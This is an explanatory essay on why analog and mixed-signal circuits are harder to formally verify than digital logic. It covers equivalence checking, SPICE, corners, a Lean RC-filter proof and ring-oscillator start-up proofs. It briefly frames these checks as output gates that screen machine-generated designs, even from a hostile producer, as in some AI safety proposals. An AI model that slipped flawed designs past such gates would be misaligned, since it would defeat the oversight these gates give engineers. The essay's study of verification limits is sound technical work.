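# Why analog and mixed-signal circuits resist formal checking of machine-generated designs

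## How digital and analog circuits are checked before manufacture

Circuit verification means checking, before a chip is made, that its design will behave as intended. Nobody can edit a finished chip, so a fault found after manufacture often requires a "respin", in which the designers correct the design and the factory makes the chip again. Digital circuits compute with two values, 0 and 1. Analog circuits amplify, filter or generate continuously varying voltages and currents, and radio-frequency circuits do the same for very fast signals. A mixed-signal circuit, such as the converter that turns a microphone's voltage into numbers, has both analog and digital parts.

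Programs, including language models, now write and rewrite circuit designs. An output gate is a check that a machine-generated design must pass before anyone uses it. If the gate is strong enough, it does not matter whether the producer was skilled, careless or hostile, which is why some AI safety proposals would put proof-based output gates on AI systems in general. For digital logic, such a check can often replace trust in the machine that produced the design. Analog circuits are much harder to check this way, partly because of their physics and partly because of limits on what engineers can compute.

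### Digital logic

Digital and analog circuits both consist of transistors and carry continuous voltages, but they differ in how the next stage interprets those voltages. *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, starts with an example of a system that fails. A chain of blocks carries a picture as a voltage, with 0 V for black and 1 V for white, and each block should either copy or invert its input. A real copying block outputs V + ε instead of V. Because V + ε is also a valid value, representing a slightly different shade of gray, later blocks have no basis for removing the error. The errors accumulate, so longer chains produce blurrier pictures.

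The digital convention allows only two values, 0 and 1, and leaves a gap between their voltage ranges. In the notes' example inverter, an output of 0.5 V or less counts as 0, while the next input must accept anything up to 1 V as 0. An output of 3.5 V or more counts as 1, and the next input must accept anything from 3 V up as 1. Half a volt of noise on the wire therefore does no harm, and the next stage outputs a clean value. Because every stage restores its signal, a circuit of any size that joins such stages without feedback loops obeys the same convention as its parts. Engineers can then ignore the voltages and treat the circuit as a function from bits to bits. This guarantee covers only valid inputs. An input voltage in the gap can lead to metastability, a state balanced between 0 and 1.

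A circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and one with memory has a finite, if often enormous, number of states, so whether a new design matches an old one has a definite answer. Equivalence checking means proving that two descriptions of a circuit behave the same, usually by building a "miter". *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) defines a miter as a circuit in which both designs receive the same inputs, an XOR gate compares each pair of outputs and gives 1 when they differ, and an OR gate combines the results. The two designs are equivalent if the miter's output is always 0.

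For example, a program might propose replacing a trusted NAND gate, f = NOT (a AND b), with an OR gate on inverted inputs, g = (NOT a) OR (NOT b). The miter's output is 1 only when f and g differ, which could happen in two ways. If f = 1 and g = 0, then a = b = 1, because an OR gives 0 only when both its inputs are 0. But a = b = 1 makes f = 0, which is a contradiction. If f = 0 and g = 1, then a AND b must be 1, so again a = b = 1, which makes g = 0, another contradiction. The circuits therefore agree on every input, and the replacement is safe. If the program had proposed (NOT a) AND (NOT b) instead, the input a = 0, b = 1 would have revealed the mistake, because f gives 1 there and the replacement gives 0.

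A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, automates this reasoning. Any values it finds that set the miter to 1 are an input for which the circuits give different outputs. If it proves that no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent. The solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) also log their deductions in standard proof formats, so a separate checker can confirm that the circuits are equivalent without anyone having to trust the solver. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test one by one, but a chain of deductions can cover them all.

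Automatic checks already screen circuit designs produced by language models. In *ARES* (2026), a model rewrites the code that describes a digital circuit to improve its power, speed and area. The test bench (the stimuli, measurements and pass limits engineers use to simulate and judge a circuit) applies 10,000 random inputs. Random inputs cannot exercise every structure, so a commercial tool must also prove each rewrite equivalent to the original. That proof covers only the code. Synthesis software then turns the code into a netlist, the text list of components and their connections, which gets only the random test. The agents in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) save power by switching off the clock in idle parts of a chip. When a rewrite fails its equivalence check, the system returns the error messages to the agent, which tries again. After ten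 attempts without an acceptable design, the system discards that agent's changes.

Industry also uses machine-generated circuits, which engineers don't need to find intuitive if they can prove them correct. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips. The change had to pass verification of functional correctness. Google DeepMind (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it was built into the next generation of the chips.

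Solvers struggle to prove equivalence even for some digital circuits. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) points to regions dense in XOR gates and to optimization so aggressive that the two designs no longer have a similar structure. An equivalence proof also needs a trusted reference design, and it does not detect errors in that reference. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) finds that simulation is still the dominant method of functional verification for digital hardware as a whole.

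### The circuit equation

In an analog circuit, every voltage within the working range is a valid signal value, so no stage can restore a signal to its correct value. The designer first picks a topology (which components connect to which) and then a sizing (their dimensions and values). *Analog and Mixed Signal Verification*, Jones's tutorial from the chip company Rambus, describes this work as optimization in which some quantities must meet their limits and the others should be as good as possible. It also says that correctness is much harder to measure than in digital logic.

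The physics comes from two places. Kirchhoff's laws require that the currents into each node sum to zero and that the voltages around each loop do too. Device models, equations fitted to measurements, predict a transistor's currents and charges from its voltages. Keiter, Verley and Thornquist, in *Xyce*, an overview of a simulator from Sandia National Laboratories, combine the two as f(x) + dq/dt = b(t), where f stands for the static elements, q for those that store charge or magnetic flux, and b for the inputs. With inputs and parameters written out, the general form is

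F(x, dx/dt, u, p) = 0.

The state x holds the node voltages and some of the currents. The input u holds the external signals as functions of time. The parameters p, which stay fixed during a run, are the transistor dimensions, resistances, temperature, supply voltage and the constants inside the device models.

A one-transistor amplifier makes this concrete. A resistor R connects the supply V_DD to an output node at voltage v, a transistor draws a current I from that node under the control of the input voltage u, and a capacitor C loads the node. Kirchhoff's current law gives

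C dv/dt + I(u, v, p) − (V_DD − v)/R = 0.

The simplest transistor model is a square law, I = (k/2)(u − V_T)², where I is the drain current, u is the gate-to-source voltage, V_T is the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, and k depends on the transistor's dimensions. The law holds while the drain-to-source voltage v stays above u − V_T; below that, a second formula applies. Chip factories supply far more detailed models in a process design kit (PDK), along with layout rules and data on manufacturing variation.

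### What SPICE computes

SPICE is a family of simulators dating from the 1970s. A SPICE simulation numerically solves a netlist's circuit equations for one set of inputs, parameters and starting conditions. The manual for ngspice, an open-source SPICE simulator, describes several analyses, four of which matter most here.

DC analysis is used to find a circuit's resting point, where nothing changes with time, so it treats capacitors as open circuits and inductors as plain wires. In the amplifier with V_DD = 1.8 V, R = 10 kΩ, k = 1 mA/V², V_T = 0.5 V and u = 0.9 V, the transistor draws 0.08 mA and the output rests at 1.0 V. For larger circuits, the simulator refines a guess until successive voltage estimates agree to within 0.1 percent or a microvolt, whichever is larger. A nonlinear circuit can have several solutions, but the analysis returns only one and does not indicate that others exist.

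AC analysis approximates each transistor's behavior with a straight line through its resting point and computes the response to sine waves at a range of frequencies. The slope of the square law at 0.9 V is 0.4 mA/V, which gives the amplifier a gain of −4, and with C = 1 pF the gain begins to fall at around 16 MHz. The approximation is valid only for small signals. If the input jumps by 0.5 V, it gives an output of −1.0 V, which the circuit cannot produce.

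Transient analysis drops that assumption. It starts from a DC solution and advances the full equations through time. For the same jump, the output in the simple transistor model settles at 0.2 V. Each result holds for only one input waveform and one starting point, and the simulation can take a long time. Keiter and colleagues describe a chip with roughly two million unknowns that took nearly two weeks to simulate in serial and about a day on a parallel machine.

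Noise analysis adds up the random fluctuations each device contributes to the output at each frequency. It uses a linear approximation of the circuit and assumes that the noise is Gaussian, with statistics that do not change over time. These assumptions suit an amplifier handling small signals better than an oscillator, whose voltages change continuously.

### Specifications and variation

A specification for an analog circuit is a list of ranges on measured quantities. *SABLE* (2026), which uses a language model to optimize circuits, requires one amplifier to have a gain of at least 45 decibels (a factor of about 178) and to keep its gain above 1 up to at least 150 MHz. Its phase margin, which measures how far the amplifier is from unwanted oscillation, must be at least 45 degrees. Noise is given an upper limit. An analog radio chip can easily have 1,000 requirements, according to a business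 manager at the instrument maker Keysight quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mixed Messages Complicate Mixed-Signal*. There is no reference design for a miter to compare the circuit with, because an analog circuit meets "a target application rather than a golden specification", as *Analog-DB* (2026) puts it.

A PVT corner is a combination of manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature at which engineers simulate the circuit. Corners cover global variations, which *PPAAS* (2025) describes as affecting all devices on a chip in a similar way. If a slow process raises V_T by 50 mV, the example amplifier's gain drops from 4 to 3.5. *PVTSizing 2.0* (2026) combines five process corners with three voltages and three temperatures, for a total of 45 conditions. People choose the corners, and their choice can make the check easier to pass. *SABLE* leaves out the two most extreme of five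 corners, after finding no sizing that maintained the gain in a slow, cold circuit at 0.72 V.

Mismatch is the random difference between devices on one chip that the designer drew to be identical. Two transistors a few micrometers apart can differ significantly, according to IEEE's *Transistor Mismatch*. The spread of their threshold difference shrinks with the square root of the area of the gate, the transistor's control electrode, so halving the spread takes four times the area. A PVT corner does not capture mismatch because it shifts like devices together.

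Monte Carlo simulation repeats a simulation many times with parameters drawn at random from their assumed distributions. *AnalogScout* (2026) runs 500 such samples on its best designs and requires 95 percent of them to pass; one amplifier failed because only 91.4 percent of its samples passed. The samples varied mismatch only at the typical corner, so they don't show how mismatch would affect a cold, slow chip. Jones adds that the method has no formal notion of coverage, so an engineer can't tell how much of the circuit's behavior the samples have exercised.

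### One point or a whole set

Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of a design has a stated property for every input and state the model allows. For an analog circuit, this would mean proving that every solution of F(x, dx/dt, u, p) = 0 meets the specification for all starting states x(0) in a set X, inputs u in a set U and parameters p in a set P. Each simulation tests only one combination of starting state, input and parameters. Running 500 mismatch samples at each of 45 corners would test 22,500 combinations out of a continuum. Simulation can therefore find a violation of the specification but cannot prove that there are none, however many runs pass.

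Engineers have reason to trust corners. Many quantities rise or fall steadily with temperature or voltage, so their values at the extremes bound the values in between. But the circuit's equations don't guarantee this, and a gain can dip below its limit between two corners that both pass.

Jones reports a more interesting defense of simulation from colleagues at Rambus. They argue that because a few numbers describe a linear system completely, AC analysis determines the response to every small input at once and so already counts as a formal method. This seems right, but the analysis covers only one value of p and depends on the circuit sitting at the assumed resting point. Jones concedes that neither linear analysis nor any other technique analog designers then used could prove that it does.

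Equivalence checking is also hard to carry over to analog circuits. Zaki, Tahar and Bois (2008), in *Formal Verification of Analog and Mixed Signal Designs*, define analog equivalence with the same quantifiers, over all inputs and all parameter variations, but require the two models to agree only within a tolerance. Tolerances add up, so if a second design is within 10 mV of the first and a third is within 10 mV of the second, the third may be 20 mV from the first. Zaki and colleagues also note that analog circuits lack the canonical form that makes two digital functions easy to compare.

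Proofs over whole sets of parameters are possible for some analog circuits. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model of one such circuit. Such a proof still applies only to F, so if the device model is wrong, or if F omits the parasitics (the unintended resistances, capacitances and inductances that a physical layout adds), both the proof and the simulation are wrong.

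In 2019, Gielen, Xama and colleagues wrote in *Review of Methodologies for Pre- and Post-Silicon Analog Verification in Mixed-Signal SOCs* that industry used formal tools for digital circuits, while analog practice "still largely defaults to simulation-based validation". That has not changed much. In 2026, *SABLE*, which targets industrial design flows, and *AnalogScout* both accept circuits based on simulated corners. Semiconductor Engineering describes engineers weighing accurate SPICE simulations of the full netlist against faster ones that replace an analog block's transistors with a behavioral model, a simplified description of the block. An executive at the chipmaker Rapidus told the magazine that first-time success rates are typically 10 to 15 percent lower for chips with analog content than for purely digital ones. Reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state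 a modeled system can reach, has begun to attract interest, but the trade site SemiWiki sees it as a way to explore designs quickly, with standard methods still used for final approval.

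## A resistor-capacitor filter proved in Lean

An RC low-pass filter is one of the simplest analog circuits. A resistor carries the signal from the input to the output, and a capacitor connects the output to ground. The capacitor takes time to charge, so the output follows slow changes in the input but barely responds to fast ones. The circuit has no transistors and its equation is linear, so it avoids most of the usual difficulties of analog verification.

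Zhang and Pong (2026), in *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory*, proved the textbook behavior of an ideal RC filter in Lean 4. Lean is a proof assistant. People, and increasingly AI systems, write definitions, theorems and proofs in it, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step.

### From components to a theorem

The proof concerns a sine-wave input that has been running long enough for start-up effects to die away. A complex number can then represent each voltage or current, with its size giving the wave's amplitude and its angle giving the timing. Impedance, Z, replaces resistance in Ohm's law, so V = IZ. A resistor has impedance R and a capacitor has impedance 1/(jωC), where j is the square root of −1 and ω is 2π times the frequency.

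At zero frequency this formula divides by zero. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which would turn the capacitor into a plain wire and hold the output at 0 V. But a real capacitor blocks steady current, so the output equals the input. The kernel would still accept proofs about the wrong circuit, because every step would follow from the definitions. Zhang and Pong avoid this by defining an impedance as either a finite number, for which V = IZ, or an open circuit, for which I = 0. A capacitor counts as an open circuit when its capacitance or the frequency is zero.

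They then define a series circuit of two elements. The definition requires each element to obey its own law, both to carry the same current, and the voltages across them to match the voltages at the source, the middle node and ground. For finite impedances, the ratio of output to input follows:

H = Z₂/(Z₁ + Z₂).

With a resistor as the first element and a capacitor as the second, this becomes

H = (1/(jωC)) / (R + 1/(jωC)) = 1/(1 + jωRC).

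The Lean theorem states that the circuit has this response for all non-negative real R, C and ω, provided that the input is not zero. A second theorem states that the filter is low-pass whenever R and C are positive. Zhang and Pong define "low-pass" to mean that H tends to 1 as the frequency goes to zero and to 0 as the frequency goes to infinity.

### Earlier proofs about analog circuits

Researchers were applying theorem provers to analog circuits long before this. In 2009, Denman, Akbarpour and colleagues cited two earlier examples in *Formal Verification of Analog Designs using MetiTarski*. Ghosh and Vemuri had used the prover PVS in 1999 to compare synthesized analog designs with their specifications, and Hanna had reasoned about the voltages and currents inside a NOT gate in 2000. Denman and colleagues wanted more automation, so they used their prover MetiTarski, which proves inequalities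 by replacing functions such as exponentials with simpler upper and lower bounds. They showed that a tunnel-diode oscillator with certain component values would not oscillate, and that with other values its voltage and current would stay within limits. Both results depend on a piecewise-linear approximation of the diode and on solutions from the algebra program Maple, which they assumed were correct.

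The closest precedent for the Lean filter is Taqdees and Hasan's *Formally Verifying Transfer Functions of Linear Analog Circuits* (2017). Working in the proof assistant HOL Light, they defined resistors, inductors and capacitors by their voltages and currents over time and added Kirchhoff's laws. They then proved that a circuit's connections imply its differential equation, and that the equation implies the transfer function (the ratio H as a function of frequency). In one respect this goes deeper than the Lean proof, which assumes the sine-wave method. Their library of definitions and proofs took about 5,000 lines of code and 800 hours. Proofs for two Sallen-Key low-pass filters, a common design built around an amplifier, then took 650 lines and a couple of hours.

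Rashid, Gauhar and Hasan (2020), in *FASiM*, automated much of this for ten kinds of filter, including the RC low-pass filter. An engineer draws the circuit in Simulink, a modeling program, and a translator passes the coefficients of its transfer function to HOL Light. The resulting theorem holds only for those numbers. In one Sallen-Key example, the component values give a coefficient of exactly 3,906,250,000, but the theorem contains 3,906,249,999.75586. The difference is harmless, but HOL Light could not detect it because the step from circuit to coefficients happens outside the proof.

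Other work has gone beyond filters. *Extending ACL2 with SMT Solvers* (2015) reports a proof for the hardest of four phases in the convergence of a digital phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronizes one signal with another, and leaves the other three phases for later. *Toward a Lean Formalization of Analog Computing with Microwaves* (Nerini, Liu and Clerckx, 2026) uses Lean to characterize every signal transformation that engineers can build from ideal versions of two microwave components. The theorem covers networks of any size.

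Zhang and Pong make a small, carefully defined start on a circuit library in Lean, which they describe as a first step. They cite none of the HOL Light circuit work, and they had not yet released their code when the paper appeared.

### Between the theorem and the specification

Nerini and colleagues point out that a reader who trusts Lean need not check the proofs, only whether the definitions and theorem statements capture the intended concepts. This check is short for the RC filter, but it reveals several problems.

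Suppose a program proposes R = 10 kΩ and C = 1 pF. Engineers usually describe such a filter by its cut-off frequency, 1/(2πRC), where the output amplitude is about 71 percent of the input. For these values, the cut-off is 15.9 MHz. Zhang and Pong acknowledge that the Lean definition of "low-pass" does not mention a cut-off. An output gate that required only a proof of this property would accept every positive R and C, including a 10 Ω resistor, which with the same capacitor moves the cut-off to 15.9 GHz.

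The definition also admits filters that strongly amplify some frequencies. Adding an inductor L in series with the resistor gives the response 1/(1 + jωRC − ω²LC), which still tends to 1 at low frequencies and 0 at high ones. But with R = 1 Ω, L = 1 µH and C = 1 nF, the circuit amplifies signals near 5 MHz by a factor of about 32. The definition excludes the Sallen-Key filter in Rashid and colleagues, which any engineer would call low-pass, because its gain at zero frequency is 2 instead of 1.

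A longer proof can fix all of this once someone writes down what the filter should do. For the RC circuit, it would not be much longer. The amplitude of H is 1/√(1 + (ωRC)²), which falls steadily as the frequency rises, so there is no resonance and exactly one cut-off. But a person still has to compare the theorem with the specification, and can get it wrong.

An amplifier example in Denman and colleagues seems to be such a case. The specification requires a gain above 57,000 between 100 and 120 Hz, but the prover input printed in the paper requires only a gain above 5,700. This may be a misprint. The units also look wrong, because the gain formula comes from a transfer function in radians per second, and the input uses the numbers 100 to 120 without multiplying them by 2π. With that factor included, the printed formula gives gains of roughly 37,000 to 46,000, which are above the limit in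 the prover input but below the one in the specification. The amplifier would then not meet its requirement even if MetiTarski's proof were correct.

### Between ideal and real components

The Lean filter is "unloaded", meaning nothing draws current from its output. In a real system, something usually does. If the next stage behaves like a 10 kΩ resistor to ground, the two equal resistors divide the voltage, and the gain at zero frequency drops from 1 to 0.5. The loaded circuit no longer meets the definition of a low-pass filter used in the proof. Its cut-off also doubles to 31.8 MHz, because the capacitor now charges and discharges through both resistors in parallel.

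A real capacitor leaks even without a load. *Passive Elements*, a page from the open GF180MCU process design kit, lists a typical capacitance of 1.5 fF per square micrometer and a maximum leakage of 1 pA per square micrometer at 6 V. A 1 pF capacitor would occupy about 667 square micrometers and could leak 0.67 nA, equivalent to a 9 GΩ resistor in parallel. That lowers the gain at zero frequency by about one part in a million. The loss is negligible in practice, but it violates a definition that requires a limit of exactly 1, so a theorem about real components needs tolerances.

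The ideal model also has no noise. Heat makes the electrons in a resistor move at random, which produces a small fluctuating voltage. Its mean square is 4kTR for each hertz of bandwidth, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The filter passes an effective noise bandwidth of 1/(4RC), so the mean square voltage on the capacitor is

4kTR × 1/(4RC) = kT/C.

Noé gives the same result in *kT/C noise*. The resistance cancels because a larger resistor produces more noise per hertz but lets through a narrower band. At 300 K, a 1 pF capacitor has a typical (root-mean-square) noise voltage of √(kT/C), or about 64 µV. This is fairly harmless if the filter feeds a 10-bit converter with a 1 V range, which has steps of about 1 mV. A 16-bit converter with the same range has steps of 15 µV, so the noise would swamp the last two bits. Halving the noise voltage takes four times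 the capacitance, which also lowers the cut-off frequency to a quarter unless the designer reduces R.

A longer proof could include the load, the leakage and the noise, since each adds known terms to the equations. But the usual Gaussian model of noise has no maximum value, so a proof could show only that the noise very rarely exceeds, say, 400 µV, not that it never does.

Narayanan, Akbarpour and colleagues took this route in *Formal verification of analog circuits in the presence of noise* (2010) for two circuits, a voltage-reference bias circuit and an integrator built around an amplifier. They described the noise with stochastic differential equations, which contain a random term, solved these exactly and passed the solutions to MetiTarski together with manufacturing variation. The approach does not extend easily to other circuits because most have no such exact solution, as Narayanan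 writes in *A Framework for Noise Analysis and Verification of Analog Circuits* (2012), which uses simulation instead. In those simulations, properties that held without noise failed when noise and manufacturing variation were included. One of the simulated circuits was a tunnel-diode oscillator, the type that Denman and colleagues had analyzed without noise.

The proof for a two-component filter uses an ideal model mostly for convenience, and more work would remove the need for it. For larger circuits, a more realistic model can make a proof infeasible.

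### Between the model and the manufactured part

A designer can ask for 10 kΩ and 1 pF, but the factory will deliver slightly different values. *Passive Elements* gives a range of 1.27 to 1.73 fF per square micrometer for the capacitor, or about ±15 percent. If the resistor varies as much, the cut-off can fall from about 12 MHz, when both values are high, to 22 MHz, when both are low. Vemulapalli, Hanumolu and colleagues (2005) reported that on-chip resistors and capacitors can each vary by more than 25 percent. Errors of 25 percent in both would widen the range to roughly 10 to 28 MHz.

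Lean could handle this spread easily. The cut-off always falls when R or C rises, so for this circuit, checking the two extreme combinations is provably enough to bound every case in between. The theorem would state that if R and C are within 15 percent of their nominal values, the cut-off lies between 12.0 and 22.1 MHz.

A proof cannot establish that the factory's range holds for the 1 pF capacitor. The range comes from measurements on a test capacitor of 350 by 50 micrometers, about 26 times the area of the 1 pF one, and it may not hold for a smaller capacitor, on a different wafer, or after a change in the production process. A longer proof can state more of these assumptions and show which ones the result depends on, but somebody has to measure parts to find out whether they are true.

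Engineers often avoid relying on the absolute values. The same design kit lists a mismatch of at most 1 percent between adjacent 1 pF capacitors, so a circuit whose behavior depends on the ratio of two capacitors is much more predictable than one that depends on RC. When a filter needs an accurate RC, the usual remedy, according to Vemulapalli and colleagues, is to trim the components or add a circuit that tunes the filter automatically on the finished chip.

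## Proofs about a ring oscillator and a phase-locked loop

The RC filter has exactly one resting state for each constant input, but circuits with transistors can have several. The voltages at power-up can determine which one a circuit settles in. In 2008, Rambus engineers published two small industrial circuits as challenges for researchers in formal verification. One was an oscillator with 16 transistors, and the other was a phase-locked loop, a mixed-signal circuit that keeps a fast oscillator in step with a slower, more accurate signal. Circuits of both types had failed in practice after simulation had missed the fault.

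### An oscillator that can get stuck

An inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. A ring with an odd number of inverters has no consistent arrangement of high and low voltages, so it keeps switching. A ring with an even number can settle into alternating high and low voltages and stop switching. Designers still want oscillators with an even number of stages because these supply several copies of a signal at evenly spaced delays.

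The Rambus circuit has four nodes, X1 to X4, joined in a ring by four forward inverters. One pair of cross-coupling inverters pushes X1 and X3 toward opposite voltages, and a second pair does the same to X2 and X4. The forward ring on its own would settle with X1 and X3 at the same voltage, so the two groups of inverters oppose each other. The outcome depends on s, the ratio of the cross-coupling inverters' size to the forward inverters' size. The circuit stops in one of two states if s is small, because the forward ring dominates, and in one of four if s is large, because each cross-coupled pair acts as a memory cell. For values of s in between, neither group dominates and the voltages oscillate. Jones adds that for some sizes the behavior depends on the starting voltages.

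Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011) describe a chip with this fault in *Stable Equilibrium State Analysis of the Differential Ring Oscillator*. Their four-stage oscillator had no start-up circuit and was locked in a stable state when they measured it. A second version with a start-up circuit oscillated.

Simulation can miss the problem because SPICE begins a transient analysis from a DC solution, and a working oscillator has no stable one. Designers therefore set some starting voltages by hand, or ramp the supply up from zero and let small numerical errors determine how the circuit evolves. Zaki, Mitchell and Greenstreet point out in *DC Operating Point Analysis* (2009) that these workarounds impose conditions that don't hold on a real chip, and so can hide design errors.

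### Ruling out stuck states

Mark Greenstreet and Suwen Yang of the University of British Columbia answered part of the challenge in 2008. A stuck circuit sits at a DC equilibrium, where every voltage stays constant. It remains there only if the equilibrium is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away. Finding every equilibrium and showing that none is stable therefore rules out sticking.

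The circuit obeys dx/dt = f(x), where x stands for the node voltages, and its equilibria are the solutions of f(x) = 0. To find all of them, Greenstreet and Yang used the fact that a transistor's current changes in only one direction as any one of its voltages rises. *Oscillator Verification with Probability One* (Yan and Greenstreet, 2012) reports that this reduced the search to a single variable, however many stages the ring has.

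The next step is to test each equilibrium for stability. A simplified calculation shows how this works at the "middle" equilibrium, where all four nodes have the same voltage. For small deviations, suppose a forward inverter delivers a current of −g·v_in − h·v_out to its output node, which gives it a gain of g/h. A cross-coupling inverter delivers s times as much. Let d₁ be the voltage difference between X1 and X3, d₂ the difference between X2 and X4, and C the capacitance at each node. Kirchhoff's current law then gives

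C·dd₁/dt = (sg − (1 + s)h)·d₁ + g·d₂

C·dd₂/dt = (sg − (1 + s)h)·d₂ − g·d₁.

The eigenvalues of these equations describe how deviations evolve:

λ = (sg − (1 + s)h)/C ± jg/C.

A positive real part means deviations grow, and an imaginary part means they also oscillate. With a gain of 5 and s = 1, the real part is 3h/C, so the middle equilibrium is unstable and the circuit leaves it in a growing oscillation. The sums of the voltages in each pair follow separate equations, whose eigenvalues are both negative at s = 1, so deviations in the sums die away.

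Greenstreet and Yang tested every equilibrium in this way, using realistic transistor data. The tests showed that the circuit has no stable equilibrium when s is between 0.625 and 2.25, according to Yan and Greenstreet's conference slides.

Zaki, Mitchell and Greenstreet later automated the method for other circuits. A solver searches for boxes of voltages that might contain an equilibrium, excluding each one it finds, until it proves that the remaining space contains no equilibrium. A second tool then uses interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, to narrow each box and bound the eigenvalues inside it. However, if two equilibria lie close together in one box, the second tool may find one and miss the other without warning.

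Even a complete search proves only that the circuit will not come to rest. Its voltages could still oscillate at the wrong frequency or vary chaotically. *A startup circuit for even-stage differential ring oscillators* reports measurements on test chips that could oscillate in unwanted modes when their start-up circuit was off, especially at low temperature or with little bias current. The output frequency in such a mode can be too high for a phase-locked loop. An output gate that required only the equilibrium proof would accept an oscillator with this fault.

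### The case for linear analysis

Many analog designers were unenthusiastic about formal methods of this kind. Jones explains that most analog circuits behave linearly in some quantity, and that some good designers think nobody really understands a circuit without a linear model of it. Researchers trained on digital circuits tended to divide the continuous voltages into small discrete cells, which designers who already had a linear model saw as a step backward.

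Jones's colleagues at Rambus went further and counted AC analysis as a formal method. AC analysis leaves out distortion and limits on how fast the output can change, but the digital abstraction similarly leaves out noise and delay. They also extended the method to circuits that are linear in something other than voltage or current, such as a phase-locked loop, which is roughly linear in phase.

This is a good argument for properties such as gain and bandwidth. But Jones conceded that designers could not prove that a circuit sits at its assumed resting point, and the ring oscillator shows why that matters. At s = 3, with the same gain of 5, the real part of the eigenvalues at the middle equilibrium is 11h/C, so linear analysis predicts a growing oscillation, as it does at s = 1. But 3 is above Greenstreet and Yang's upper limit of 2.25, so the circuit also has stable states where it can get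 stuck. These states are far from the middle equilibrium, so no linear analysis around that point can reveal them.

Formal proof and linear analysis complement each other. A proof can show that the circuit reaches its intended operating region, and linear analysis then describes how the circuit responds to small signals there.

### Following a set of states

Proving that an oscillator starts requires following the circuit from every possible starting voltage. Reachability analysis does this by tracking a set of states instead of the single state tracked in a simulation. It starts with a set S₀ of starting states and computes a set S₁ that contains every state the circuit could reach during a short time step. It then repeats the calculation from S₁. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, no behavior of the model enters that region.

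A computer can rarely represent the exact set, so it uses an enclosure, a simpler set guaranteed to contain the true one, usually with some excess. The excess can build up. Suppose the states of an oscillator rotate around a center, and the starting states form a square. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If the computer substitutes such a box every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square after one full turn, even though the true set is back where it started.

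The problem gets worse with more state variables. The smallest box around a circle has 1.3 times its area, but in four dimensions the box has about 3 times the volume of the ball inside it, and in ten dimensions about 400 times. More complicated shapes fit better but take longer to compute. Another remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces. With 16 intervals per variable, four variables give 65,536 pieces and ten give about a trillion.

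Nonlinearity adds a separate error. Many tools approximate the equations with linear ones and enlarge the set to cover the difference. In the one-transistor amplifier described earlier, an input range of ±10 mV changes the transistor current by about ±4 µA in the linear approximation, and the curvature adds up to 0.05 µA. At ±100 mV, the linear change is ten times as large, but the curvature adds up to 5 µA, a hundred times as much. A wider set therefore has a larger error, which makes the next set wider still. Polynomial zonotopes, the curved sets that Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues used for an analog neural network, can follow the true set more closely.

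### Proving that the oscillator starts

Yan and Greenstreet estimate in their slides that direct reachability analysis of the Rambus oscillator would take at least 450 days, because the computer would have to follow 65,536 small boxes of starting voltages and each would take between ten minutes and several hours. They cut the time to about 20 minutes by dividing the proof into three parts.

In the first part, they divided the four-dimensional space of voltages into 4,096 cells and computed which cells the circuit could move between. They discarded any cell that no state could enter or stay in, because the circuit soon leaves such a cell for good. They then split the remaining cells and repeated the process until only 0.45 percent of the original volume was left. There, the sum of the voltages in each pair is close to its intended value, so they could describe the circuit with just the two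 voltage differences and treat the small variation in the sums as a bounded error.

The second part deals with the few starting states from which the circuit settles at the middle equilibrium instead of oscillating. If the inverters are identical and the circuit starts with X1 exactly equal to X3 and X2 to X4, each pair stays equal and the circuit converges to the middle. Yan and Greenstreet proved that every oscillator described by smooth equations has some starting states from which it fails to oscillate. The possible starting voltages fill a solid region, while the oscillation is a loop around a hole. Turning one into the other would require tearing the region, which a continuous flow cannot do.

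They therefore proved the slightly weaker result that the failing states have zero volume. Near the middle equilibrium, states that differ in certain directions move apart exponentially, with a time constant of about 20 picoseconds, so at most one of them can remain there. If the starting voltages have a smooth probability distribution, the oscillator starts with probability one. The chance that it is still stuck after a few nanoseconds is extremely small.

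For the third part, Yan and Greenstreet divided the plane of the two voltage differences into 16 wedges. They used reachability analysis to show that every remaining state moves from one wedge to the next and converges to a single cycle. This rules out chaotic behavior and unwanted modes, which the equilibrium argument could not. The cycle's frequency is a separate question. In *Verifying Robust Frequency Domain Properties of Non Linear Oscillators using SMT*, Asad, Jones and Surre developed a method for checking specifications on an oscillator's frequency content near its final cycle.

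Yan and Greenstreet report that the proof succeeds for s between about 0.67 and 2.0, though they checked the second part only at closely spaced values of s. Between 2.0 and 2.25 the proof fails even though the circuit has no stable equilibrium, probably because the enclosures are too loose. An output gate based on this proof would reject some oscillators that work.

The result also depends on the transistor model. Yan and Greenstreet fitted their equations to simulated currents, with errors below 1 percent. Their lower limit for s is 0.673, up from the earlier 0.625, and they suspect that the factory's transistor models had changed since then. A circuit with s = 0.65 would have passed the 2008 test, but the 2012 proof does not cover it.

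The proof assumes that all forward inverters are the same size as each other, and likewise all cross-coupling inverters, so it does not cover mismatch. Seoul National University's *GCHECK* instead tests start-up by simulation. It runs 1,000 Monte Carlo samples for each of 7 to 60 starting conditions, which takes up to four hours. It has found oscillators that oscillate falsely, behave chaotically or do not start, but it can examine only a finite number of cases.

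### A phase-locked loop

Jones lists three failures that simulation had missed in phase-locked loops. The oscillator may not start, the loop may lock to the wrong frequency, or the output may dither around the right one. Most failures depend on interactions between components, so they can occur even after engineers have verified each one separately.

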